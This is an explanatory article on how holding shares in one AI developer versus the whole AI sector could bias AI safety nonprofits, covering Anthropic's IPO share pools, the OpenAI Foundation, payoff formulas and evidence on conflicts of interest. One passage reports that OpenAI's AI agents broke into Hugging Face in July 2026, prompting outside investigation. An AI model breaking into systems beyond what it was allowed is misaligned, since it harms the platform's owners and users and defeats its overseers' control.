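# Stakes in a single AI developer versus the whole AI sector: how each kind of holding pulls an AI safety organization's judgment

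## Who holds shares in one AI developer, and who holds the whole sector

AI safety organizations, which are mostly nonprofits, rate AI companies, study their models, or lobby governments about them. They depend on donations, and several of the field's largest donors were early investors in these companies. Some organizations may own shares in them too, and many more hope for gifts from people who do.

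An organization that holds shares in one AI developer gains when that developer beats its rivals, so it has a reason to favor that company. If its shares are spread across the AI industry, it has little stake in which company wins, but it could lose a lot if a new law or a halt in development lowers the value of all its shares, so it has a reason to protect the industry.

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. A single-lab stake is a holding whose AI exposure is mostly shares in one frontier lab. A sector-wide holding is spread over many AI companies, including chipmakers and cloud providers as well as labs. The values of the two can move in opposite directions on the same day. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reported for Fortune that on November 23, 2026 the Nasdaq rose roughly 6% on the news that Jensen Huang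 was back as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%.

Nonprofits that hold the whole AI sector usually do so incidentally, by owning index funds. Anthropic is about to join the Nasdaq-100, according to *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, and a fund that tracks that index will then hold Anthropic alongside its suppliers and competitors. The companies also own shares in one another. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven firms (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC) bought about $26 billion of its stock in a private sale alongside its initial public offering. Microsoft also held roughly 27% of OpenAI in October 2025. Someone who owns only Microsoft shares therefore has a small stake in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, so the difference between holding one developer and holding the sector is a matter of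 degree.

A conflict of interest is a financial or personal interest that could sway a judgment, whether or not it does. A rater who owns Anthropic shares has a conflict even if they score Anthropic with perfect fairness, so the term is not an accusation, though people tend to hear it as one. The interest need not be financial. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025) points out that in March 2025 the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can, in theory, exercise significant control over Anthropic. Selling shares would not remove that tie.

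### Owning, depending and hoping

An organization has a direct stake when it owns the shares itself. The clearest example is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and holds about a quarter of it.

An AI safety organization has an indirect stake in a lab when it owns no shares but depends on a funder whose giving rises and falls with the lab's share price. The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. Those grantees hold no OpenAI stock, but any that rely on the Foundation can hope for more funding in a year when OpenAI does well.

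An expected stake consists of shares, or gifts funded by shares, that an organization hopes to receive. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026, Associated Press) reports that GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, spent part of 2026 building a supply chain for mobile phones so that it could absorb a surge of donations. It has already spent money in anticipation of gifts that donors have not made. GiveDirectly does not grade AI labs, so hoping for these gifts creates no conflict in its main work. A safety organization that hired staff in expectation of similar gifts would have a conflict, but its balance sheet would not show the expected gifts.

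Expected stakes are easy to overlook for that reason. At the end of 2026, they are probably the largest of the three for safety organizations, because Anthropic's people still hold most of the shares they mean to give away.

### How Anthropic's shares reach nonprofits

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The offering raised about $93.5 billion, including the extra shares the banks bought under their option; reports of $81.3 billion exclude those shares. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive but do not yet hold.

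The first channel is employees' gifts of shares. Anthropic matches these gifts three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones, and about half the staff take part. A longer-serving employee who gives 1,000 shares therefore sends 4,000 to charity. According to Canelakes, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the match would add roughly $53 billion, at $95 a share. That is 2.3 matching shares for each one pledged, which suggests that around two thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate.

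Much of this passes through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts in which the donor gives up ownership of the money or shares but recommends which charities receive grants. Anthropic works with several providers of these accounts, including Daffy. The law sets no minimum annual payout from an account, so the money can stay there for years before a nonprofit receives it. While the account holds Anthropic stock, the size of the eventual grant depends on Anthropic's share price. Once the provider sells the stock and buys a broader mix of investments, the grant depends less on Anthropic, or not at all, even though the donor's employer hasn't changed.

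Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. In its registration filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients, so a nonprofit that displeased a founder would have no claim on any of the shares.

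Anthropic set up the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 with 5% of its shares, or 846.8 million shares. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic suggested large donations to traditional nonprofits as one possible use and ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic expects most of its own safety research to stay inside the company. It is not yet clear whether the fund will make grants to outside safety organizations.

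For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, the fund's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which puts the first step at $124.50 a share. If the price reached that level and the board added the full 2%, the fund's original shares would have risen from about $70 billion to about $105 billion, and the new shares would add about $45 billion. The fund would have more than doubled on a 50% rise in the share price. Anyone hoping for a grant from it therefore gains from Anthropic's success faster than an ordinary shareholder does.

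The table compares the four pools. The last price column shows the earlier figures scaled up to the price on December 3, 2026.

| Pool of shares | At the $83 offer price | At about $121 | What delays or weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $102 billion | No timetable for grants yet |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20 billion | $29 billion | Lockup of up to 180 days, then no payout deadline in donor-advised funds |
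| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | $68 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| Founders' 80% pledge | $112 billion | $163 billion | Revocable; lockup of up to 365 days |

Leaving out the founders, the total moves by about $1.6 billion for every dollar on the share price.

A lockup is a period after a stock market listing in which existing holders may not sell their shares. For most holders of Anthropic stock it lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares before the spring. The founders must wait up to a year, though they can sell some of their shares after around 180 days. For several months, a large group of potential donors therefore cannot diversify, and the value of the donations nonprofits are seeking from them depends on the price of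 a single stock.

That price has been volatile. The shares opened at $111.50, closed their first day at $97.17, and fell as low as $73.85 the next week, well under the offer price, before closing at $106.45 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On December 3, the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 reported that they were up 6.3% at $118.855 in early trading (*Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高*, 2026) and finished the day up 8.3%, at a record close (*Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高*, 2026). These figures imply a close of about $121, less than 3% below the level at which the board may enlarge the fund.

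Published market values for the company disagree by more than the price can explain. The early-trading figure on December 3 was $1.57 trillion, barely above the $1.5 trillion at the offer price, although the shares had risen by more than 40% in between. The cause is the share count. Dividing $1.57 trillion by the price gives about 13.2 billion shares. The $1.27 trillion at $96 that appeared on Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* on the first day of trading gives the same number. The $1.5 trillion figure rests on roughly 18 billion, the fully diluted count, and on that basis the company was worth about $2.2 trillion at the December 3 close. (Google Finance also listed 7.58 billion shares outstanding, presumably a count that leaves out some classes of stock.)

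Applying a fully diluted percentage to a company's market value can understate a stake. The Public Benefit Fund began with 5% of the fully diluted shares. Five percent of the $1.57 trillion market value is $78 billion, but the fund's 846.8 million shares were worth just over $100 billion at that morning's price. Multiplying the number of shares by the price is safer.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In an October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

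That is still the percentage OpenAI gives, and Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, repeated it for Axios a year later, but it describes the Foundation's stake when the restructuring closed. OpenAI has raised a great deal of capital since then, and new shares shrink an existing holder's percentage unless that holder buys some, so the Foundation's percentage may well be lower now. The dollar value of its holdings has risen. The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million. At the end of the year it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpted.

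Like Anthropic's fund, the Foundation gains more than proportionally if the company does very well. It holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI presents the arrangement as a virtue, explaining correctly that the company's success will raise the value of the nonprofit's stake and so pay for its philanthropy. This dependence on one company's success also makes the holding a single-lab stake.

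The OpenAI Foundation is unusual in that it both owns a stake in an AI developer and oversees that developer's safety. It appoints every member of the company's board, and one of its own committees oversees safety and security across OpenAI. If that committee held back a model and the share price fell as a result, the Foundation's endowment would lose value. OpenAI has separated the roles slightly. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He therefore doesn't have a director's duties to the company, but his committee's decisions can still affect the Foundation's endowment.

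*Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* reports that much of the Foundation's wealth exists on paper and is not cash available for grants. In the same article, Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a nonprofit coalition that watches OpenAI, asked whether the Foundation was real or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk" (Altman is OpenAI's chief executive). His complaint is more about control than share prices, but the two problems compound each other for a grantee, which has to consider both its funder's wealth and who directs it.

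### The worry as people in the field first put it

Much of the money in AI safety comes from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving where it does the most good. On April 6, 2025, a user who posts as Jason on the movement's online forum described the problem in a comment under burner2's post. He was replying to Ozzie Gooen, who had guessed that people aligned with the movement held Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more.

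Jason worried that the entanglement could lead people in the movement to err by "pulling punches on Anthropic, punching extra-hard on OpenAI", or by slanting policy proposals in Anthropic's favor. A stake in a single lab would produce all of these distortions. A holder of the whole sector would have no reason to be harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic.

He added two points that people often leave out when they repeat the line. Critics may stay quiet because they expect funders with ties to Anthropic to punish criticism, even if those funders never would. And an outside observer who knows about the money will reasonably discount what the movement says about AI companies, so its organizations have to prove that the money didn't shape their proposals. Jason thought that would be hard in such a technical field, and he expected a rival such as OpenAI to raise the issue whenever safety advocates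 gained influence. He tentatively suggested some kind of firewall between the funders with ties to Anthropic and the people who choose the grants.

The comment is an argument about incentives and gives no example of a softened report or a skewed proposal. The same discussion also contains some evidence against it. An Anthropic employee remarked there that much of the strongest opposition to the company also comes from people associated with effective altruism. Jason himself allowed that the movement's concern for its own reputation might largely offset the incentive in the dispute at hand, which was over how Anthropic talks about effective altruism. He said he would feel the conflict differently over more substantive concerns about the company. The sums involved have grown since then. At the price of early December 2026, the founders' pledge alone would come to more than five times the upper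 figure in Gooen's guess, though nobody knows how much of it will go to causes the movement favors.

A longer version, *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, appeared on the forum in 2026. It argues that dependence on a funder does damage once it erodes an organization's capacity to publish findings that threaten the funder, even if the organization has no such finding to publish. The proposed mechanism is selection. Anthropic's employees give to groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic carrying on, and groups that want it to stop get less, without anyone having to intervene. The obvious objection is that thousands of employees with differing views are not a bloc, and some may fund the company's critics. The essay concedes this but answers that the mechanism needs only a rough convergence among donors. It also concedes that money from governments and older foundations could dilute the effect.

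The essay's best feature is its set of predictions for the following five years. If the worry is right, money from Anthropic shares should grow to more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding, and organizations that have called for binding limits on AI development should see their funding grow more slowly than the field's. If sources outside the industry supply more than half the money and safety organizations' findings lead to binding constraints on Anthropic, the worry was wrong. The essay doesn't give the current funding percentages as a baseline, so the predictions can't yet be properly tested.

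People can have an interest in one AI developer without owning its shares. *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety* asks whether reliance on one large funder with personal ties to Anthropic has steered the field toward research and away from campaigning against labs. It also suggests that many safety advocates hope to work at a lab one day and will not denounce a future employer. That hope would give them a personal interest in one company, which would remain even if their organization sold all its shares.

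### Which safety organizations own lab shares

Very few AI safety organizations are on record as owning shares in an AI developer. The OpenAI Foundation is the only large, documented case of a nonprofit with a safety role directly holding a frontier lab's stock, and it is the lab's parent, not an independent watchdog. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit grantmaker, invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 but may have sold its shares since.

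There appears to be no well-documented case of an independent organization that rates labs, tests models or lobbies for laws directly owning AI shares. Their known ties are through their funders. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is among the biggest and has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety. Its founders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early backers of Anthropic and have since moved their stake into a nonprofit. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, has links to organizations that rate labs. Anthropic itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

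A charity can hold shares in an AI developer without announcing it, so the absence of documented owners is weak evidence that there are none. Pollard reported that a spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna had transferred shares to a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, but did not name the nonprofit. Readers of safety research therefore cannot check whether this nonprofit, which has a large stake in a single lab, paid for the work.

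## How to calculate which way a holding pulls

When an organization discloses what it or its funder owns, a reader can work out which of its decisions would make the holder richer or poorer. The calculation needs two numbers for each company: the dollars the holder has in it, and the percentage by which the decision would change its value. Multiply the two, then add up the results for all the companies:

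Payoff = (V₁ × r₁) + (V₂ × r₂) + (V₃ × r₃) + …

V is the value held in a company, and r is the percentage change in V caused by an act such as publishing a rating, backing a bill or holding back a report. If a lab's shares would have risen 3% anyway but rise 5% after a good rating, r is 2%.

Suppose a safety organization's endowment holds $60 million in AI shares. In the first case, all of it is in lab A. In the second, $12 million is in each of labs A, B and C, and $24 million is in their suppliers (chipmakers and cloud providers). The percentages below are invented, and they are larger than most real acts would cause.

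First, the organization publishes a rating that lifts A by 2% and lowers B by 2%. The endowment that holds only A gains $1.2 million. The spread endowment gains $240,000 on A and loses $240,000 on B, so its total value doesn't change.

Next, the organization helps to pass a rule that lowers every company's value by 5%. Both endowments lose $3 million.

The final example is a rule that affects the companies unevenly, so that A loses 1% of its value, B and C lose 8% each, and the suppliers lose 4%. The endowment in A loses $0.6 million. The spread endowment loses $0.12 million on A and $0.96 million each on B, C, and the suppliers as a group, or $3 million in total.

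### The shared change and the company's own change

The uneven rule is the most instructive case, because lab A loses value and still does better than its rivals. To see both effects, split each company's change into two parts. The shared part, m, is the average change across the sector, with each company weighted by its size. The company's own part, d, is whatever remains, so that r = m + d. The payoff then becomes:

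Payoff = (total AI holding × m) + (V₁ × d₁ + V₂ × d₂ + V₃ × d₃ + …)

The first term is the sector incentive, the gain or loss from AI companies rising or falling together. The second is the relative incentive, the gain from one lab doing better at its rivals' expense. Because m is the average, the companies' own parts average to zero across the sector. The second term is therefore zero for a holder whose portfolio has the same proportions as the sector, which leaves only the sector incentive.

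If the sector in the example has the same proportions as the spread endowment, the average change under the uneven rule is −5%. A's change is −1%, which is four percentage points better than the average.

| Act | Shared change | All in A: sector incentive | All in A: relative incentive | All in A: total | Spread: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: A +2%, B −2% | 0% | $0 | +$1.2M | +$1.2M | $0 |
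| Even rule: all −5% | −5% | −$3.0M | $0 | −$3.0M | −$3.0M |
| Uneven rule: A −1%, B and C −8%, suppliers −4% | −5% | −$3.0M | +$2.4M | −$0.6M | −$3.0M |

A single-lab stake carries both incentives, and they can conflict. The holder of A would rather have no rule, but if some rule is coming, the uneven one leaves it $2.4 million better off than the even one. The spread endowment loses the same $3 million under either rule, so it has a reason to oppose both and no reason to prefer one to the other. Judging an organization's position therefore requires knowing what the alternative was. A group with a stake in A that supports the uneven rule is acting against its financial interest if the alternative was no rule, but in line with it if the alternative was the even rule.

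A spread holding is neutral between companies only if its proportions match the sector's, and few holdings match exactly. Suppose A is worth twice as much as B, and a rating moves $30 billion of value from B to A, raising A's value by 2% and lowering B's by 4%. An endowment with $12 million in each gains $240,000 on A and loses $480,000 on B, so it has a small reason to favor B. An index fund that weights companies by market value avoids this because it owns the same fraction of each, so moving value from one to another doesn't change the fund's total value.

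An organization's stake in suppliers, or lack of one, can also bias its judgment. If a limit on chip purchases cut the value of suppliers by 10% and didn't affect the labs, the spread endowment would lose $2.4 million and the endowment in A would lose nothing. An organization that owned equal amounts of the three labs and no suppliers would have no financial reason to favor one lab over another, but it would have a reason to prefer rules that burden chipmakers.

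Many real holdings fall between these two cases. If the endowment in A sold half its shares and bought the sector mix with the proceeds, it would hold $36 million of A and $6 million of B. It would then gain $720,000 on A and lose $120,000 on B from the rating, for a net gain of $600,000, half the original incentive to favor A. The even rule would still cost it $3 million.

### What share prices can and cannot show

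Nobody can observe m and d directly, but past share prices help in estimating them because they show how much a company's share price tends to move with the rest of its sector.

For example, Anthropic's shares fell 1.4% on November 23, 2026, while the market rose sharply. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite rose 6.51% and the technology companies in the S&P 500 rose 9.03%. Anthropic's own change was about −7.9 percentage points if the Nasdaq represents the shared change, or about −10.5 if the technology sector does. A $60 million holding of Anthropic would have lost about $840,000 that day, while the same sum in a fund tracking the Nasdaq Composite would have gained $3.9 million.

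The good news that day was about Nvidia, whose chief executive had just returned, and the companies closest to Nvidia gained most. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, reported that during the afternoon CoreWeave was up 21% and Oracle, which like CoreWeave rents out computing power to AI developers, was up 12%. His explanation was that confidence in Nvidia helps such firms directly, while a developer like Anthropic is further down the chain. That is plausible, and it exposes a weakness in the calculation. Nvidia itself rose 30%, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*, and a company of that size can move a whole index, so some of what looks like a shared change was Nvidia's own gain.

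On Tuesday, November 24, Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks fell together while much of the rest of Wall Street rose, as Choe (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*. Judging by its later prices, Anthropic lost between 6% and 7%. On Wednesday it gained 1% while the Nasdaq fell 0.6% and Oracle fell 5%. It gained about 11% on Friday. The following Monday it rose 15.86% while the Nasdaq rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Someone who looked only at November 23 might conclude that Anthropic moves against its sector, but looking only at November 24 would lead to the opposite conclusion.

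A regression plots the company's returns over many days or weeks against the returns on a sector index and finds the straight line that fits the points best. The slope of the line, usually called beta, estimates how far the company tends to move when the index moves by 1%. In a given week, the height of the line is the shared part of the company's return, and the vertical distance from the line to that week's point is the company's own part.

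The split depends heavily on the slope (beta). With a beta of 1.5, Anthropic's expected rise on November 23 was 9.8%, which makes its own change about −11 points, compared with about −4.7 points with a beta of 0.5.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ran regressions of this type on US-listed companies. Each week they estimated how a company's previous 13 weekly returns moved with the stock market as a whole and with an "AI factor". They built the factor from the growth in tokens (the units of text that models process), spending and active users on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models. To measure the sector incentive, an analyst would keep the design but replace the factor with an index of AI shares. Borri and colleagues use two candidates in their robustness checks, a portfolio of semiconductor companies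 and a basket of seven funds that hold AI and robotics shares. The basket is probably the better choice for a lab, given how far Anthropic and the chipmakers diverged on November 23. The analyst should also leave the lab out of the index, or the regression will partly compare the lab with itself.

Thirteen weeks is a short period for estimating a single company's beta. If a lab's own weekly swings are typically about 10% and the index's about 4%, the standard error of the slope is roughly 10 ÷ (4 × √13), or 0.7. An estimated beta of 1 would then be compatible with a true beta anywhere from about −0.5 to 2.5, which is close to useless. A full year of data would narrow the range to roughly 0.3 to 1.7. Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, so even a 13-week estimate won't be possible until the second half of February 2027. Borri and colleagues can use noisy estimates because they average over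 about 680 companies in each of their groups, which a nonprofit with one large holding can't do.

A rough beta is still useful because it can change the answer. In the table, a rule that lowers the sector by 5% is assumed to lower lab A by 5% too. If A has a beta of 1.5, the same rule would lower A by 7.5%, and the endowment that holds only A would lose $4.5 million. The single-lab holder would then have a stronger reason than the spread holder to oppose sector-wide regulation, in addition to its reason to favor A.

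A beta estimated from ordinary trading weeks may mislead here, because interest rates and chip shortages drive share prices in many of those weeks, and companies may respond differently to laws. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) comes closer to what an advocacy group needs. It measures daily news coverage of four kinds of AI risk and estimates how each company's shares respond to unexpected changes in that coverage. The peaks in coverage come mainly from governance news, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, US executive orders, state laws and the companies' voluntary safety commitments. A lab's response to governance news is a better guide to how a new rule would affect it than its response to a rise in Nvidia's shares.

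Companies outside the AI sector also belong in the calculation. Borri and colleagues found that exposure to growth in AI use was most positive in retail and most negative in health and non-durable goods. Their measure tracks AI use and provides little information about the effects of regulation, so it is only weak evidence here. But an endowment in a broad index fund owns some companies that a slowdown in AI might help, so its sector incentive is probably weaker than its AI shares alone would suggest.

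### When the shares belong to a funder

When an organization's exposure comes through its funders, the formula needs one more term, a pass-through factor, p, which is the share of a funder's gain or loss that reaches the grantee:

Grantee's payoff = p × funder's payoff

Suppose the $60 million belongs to a foundation that gives away 5% of its assets each year, a fifth of it to one safety organization. The organization's pass-through factor is 5% × 20%, or 1% a year. If the foundation holds only lab A, the rating that earns it $1.2 million is worth $12,000 a year to the grantee, and the even rule costs the grantee $30,000 a year. Over ten years on the same terms, those sums total about $120,000 and $300,000. An organization with several funders should repeat the calculation for each and add the results. The effects of two funders' stakes in rival labs would partly cancel out.

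The same calculation applies to gifts that an organization only hopes to receive. A 30% chance of a $10 million gift in Anthropic shares is roughly equivalent to owning $3 million of the shares, as long as the gift stays in shares until it arrives.

Even a tiny factor can matter, because some funders are enormous. TechCrunch estimated that the giving tied to Anthropic's stock, excluding the founders' pledges, was worth about $156 billion early in the first day of trading. Canelakes found that the same method gave about $144 billion two trading days later. If an organization could expect one ten-thousandth of that pool, its expected funding would have fallen by about $1.2 million.

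TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* extends this dependence to independent scrutiny of frontier AI in general, which it says is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be deceptive. Redwood depends on philanthropy, including a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If AI shares fell sharply, the budget for examining AI companies would shrink just when, in TNW's view, the need for scrutiny grew.

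The first half of the argument is more convincing as a forecast than as a description of the present. Coefficient has so far drawn overwhelmingly on the fortune that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna made from Facebook, so a fall in Anthropic's price would not have threatened Redwood's grant in any obvious way. Facebook's parent, Meta, also builds large AI models, so any of that fortune still in Meta shares gives Coefficient's grantees an indirect stake in a different developer. Coefficient helped start Redwood and still funds it, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), and such a long relationship should help protect a grantee from a bad year in the market.

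The next wave of donors may give away a larger share of their assets when valuations rise. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion. She thought the figure could approach $100 billion a year if valuations doubled and donors also gave away a larger share. Doubling the valuations alone would produce only $74 billion, so donors would also have to give away 13% to 14% of their assets instead of 10%. If donors do become more generous when they feel rich, p rises and falls with the market, and grantees' funding changes by a larger percentage than the funders' assets do.

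The second half of TNW's argument is weaker, because whether the need for scrutiny grows when AI shares fall depends on why they fell. Audits would become more urgent if the cause was a catastrophe involving an AI system, but there might be less to audit if the technology had disappointed its investors.

The pass-through factor also leaves out what may be a grantee's biggest financial risk, that the funder dislikes a report and stops paying. If a critical report has a 5% chance of ending a $2 million annual grant, the expected cost is $100,000 a year, more than eight times the $12,000 in the example above. That cost is the same whether or not the report affects the lab's share price. It depends on how the funder feels about the lab, so a funder who sold every share but stayed close to the lab's founders could still end the grant over a critical report.

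### The objection that one report hardly matters

A skeptic could accept this arithmetic but object that the percentages are absurd, because Anthropic is worth well over a trillion dollars and no nonprofit's scorecard is going to move that value by 2%.

Borri and colleagues found that, over a five-day window around new model releases by the leading AI developers, the stocks of companies most exposed to AI outperformed those of the least exposed by 1.7%, or 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns. If a major model release moves returns only that much, a typical safety rating must move them far less.

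If the figure is 0.01% instead, a company worth $1.5 trillion still gains $150 million, which would be a remarkably large effect for one report. The endowment with $60 million in lab A would gain $6,000. Redwood's grant was about 6,000 times as large. Even for a small nonprofit that spends $2 million a year, $6,000 is 0.3% of the budget, or about one day's spending. A director who skewed a rating for that sum would be risking the organization's reputation, and probably their own career, for almost nothing. The objection is therefore right about calculated self-interest in organizations of this size.

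This argument fails for very large holders. The OpenAI Foundation held about $140 billion of OpenAI equity at the end of 2025, and 0.01% of that is $14 million. The argument is also less reassuring about legislation than about ratings. For a lobbying campaign, r is the law's effect multiplied by how much the campaign changes the law's chance of passing. If a campaign makes the even rule one percentage point more likely to pass, then r is 1% of −5%, or −0.05%. The $60 million endowment would lose an expected $30,000, and a holder of $140 billion would lose an expected $70 million. A grantee whose own share of the loss is trivial could therefore still face pressure from a funder with a great deal at stake.

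More importantly, the objection overlooks that people can favor a company without calculating anything. They may feel loyal to it, or read ambiguous evidence in its favor without noticing, and both can happen even when little money is at stake.

*The Effect of Stock Ownership on Individual Spending and Loyalty* (Medina, Mittal and Pagel, 2021) studied users of Bumped, an app that rewards shoppers with small amounts of stock in the shops they choose. After their accounts opened, users spent 40% more per week at those shops, or about $23 extra in return for roughly $1.12 in stock. That is about $20 of extra spending per dollar of stock, compared with $3.51 per dollar offered in earlier research on cashback. Some users also received a one-off grant of $5 or $10 in shares of a company such as McDonald's or Chevron, and their weekly spending there doubled. The researchers argue that the money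 can't explain the response and that loyalty mostly does. But shopping is very different from grading a company's safety practices, and these users had signed up for an app that rewards loyalty.

A randomized experiment tested views on regulation more directly and found mostly no effect. Bernard, Cade and Hodge (2018), in *Investor Behavior and the Benefits of Direct Stock Ownership*, gave business students $20 of stock in either Starbucks or one of three other companies. Several months later, they asked how the students would vote on a measure that would hurt Starbucks' finances. They preregistered their predictions and collected data from 269 students. On average, owning Starbucks stock had no significant effect on the students' views on regulation, their purchases, or whether they wanted Starbucks served at a school event. The effect on regulatory views was stronger among older students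 and US nationals, the groups most likely to vote, and Starbucks owners reported more discomfort about voting against the company's interests. Those results are secondary, and the main result should lower confidence that a token shareholding sways political judgment.

Both studies examined whether a few dollars can change behavior. Neither compared a small stake with a large one, so they don't show whether $60 million would have a larger effect. However, Medina and colleagues found a more lasting response among users who received stock for a larger share of their purchases, so the amount may matter.

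Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party skewed people's private judgments as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The two agreed, which suggests that people believed what they said. A rater who sincerely denies that a stake affected a score may therefore be mistaken, so asking raters can't settle whether it did.

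The best real-world comparison between a tie to one company and ties to several comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 panel members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company behind the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor that members with no ties had. If a member with no ties had a 60% chance of voting in favor, a member with that interest would have about a 69% chance. For members with interests in both the company and its competitors, the ratio was 1.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Milbank's press release for the journal article, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting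 in FDA Advisory Committees?*, reports that members who owned a stake only in the sponsoring company also tended to vote in its favor.

The payoff formula predicts this pattern for a vote that helps one company against its rivals, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The study can't establish that the two groups differ, because the plausible range for the second group, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from about 0.8 to 1.75 and so includes the first group's 1.49. The study is also observational, and companies may seek out experts who already think well of their drugs. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, a later analysis of FDA panels, found only a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval under the agency's narrow definition of a conflict, and a significantly negative link under a broader one. Expertise and other personal characteristics explained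 the votes better than money did.

Another of Pham-Kanter's figures bears on the objection from small effects. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsoring company alone had almost five times the odds of voting in its favor, a much higher ratio than for exclusive financial ties in general. An advisory board seat is a working relationship, and its pay doesn't normally depend on how one drug vote moves the share price. For an AI safety organization, the equivalent would be a staff member who advises a single lab, and the payoff formula would give zero for that person.

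## Checking safety ratings for a tilt toward one company

A safety rating compares AI companies with one another, so an incentive to favor one company over the others matters more here than in almost any other work a safety organization does. A rater with a stake in one lab can tilt a rating toward it without publishing anything false, because every rating depends on choices that reasonable people make differently, and the rater can make each choice the way that helps that lab.

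### Where a rater has room to choose

SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies' risk management, publishes enough detail about its scoring to show how much these choices matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria. A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%.

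The first thing to check is which indicators a rating uses. SaferAI's original ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published. The later paper counts only the company's framework, because a framework is a formal commitment and because some companies publish far more than others. Those are good reasons, but the choice still affects the ranking. Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20% on SaferAI's criteria, while AI Lab Watch, which also counts other safety practices, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

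Weights can matter just as much. SaferAI groups its criteria into four equally weighted dimensions. The last row below shows the result if governance counted for 15% and the other three split the rest equally.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% |
| Total with equal weights | 34% | 33% |
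| Total with governance at 15% | 32% | 33% |

OpenAI takes the lead if the weight on governance falls below about 19%. Equal weights are the obvious default, and nothing suggests that SaferAI picked them to help Anthropic. But anyone who cites this ranking as proof that Anthropic has the better framework is relying on that choice.

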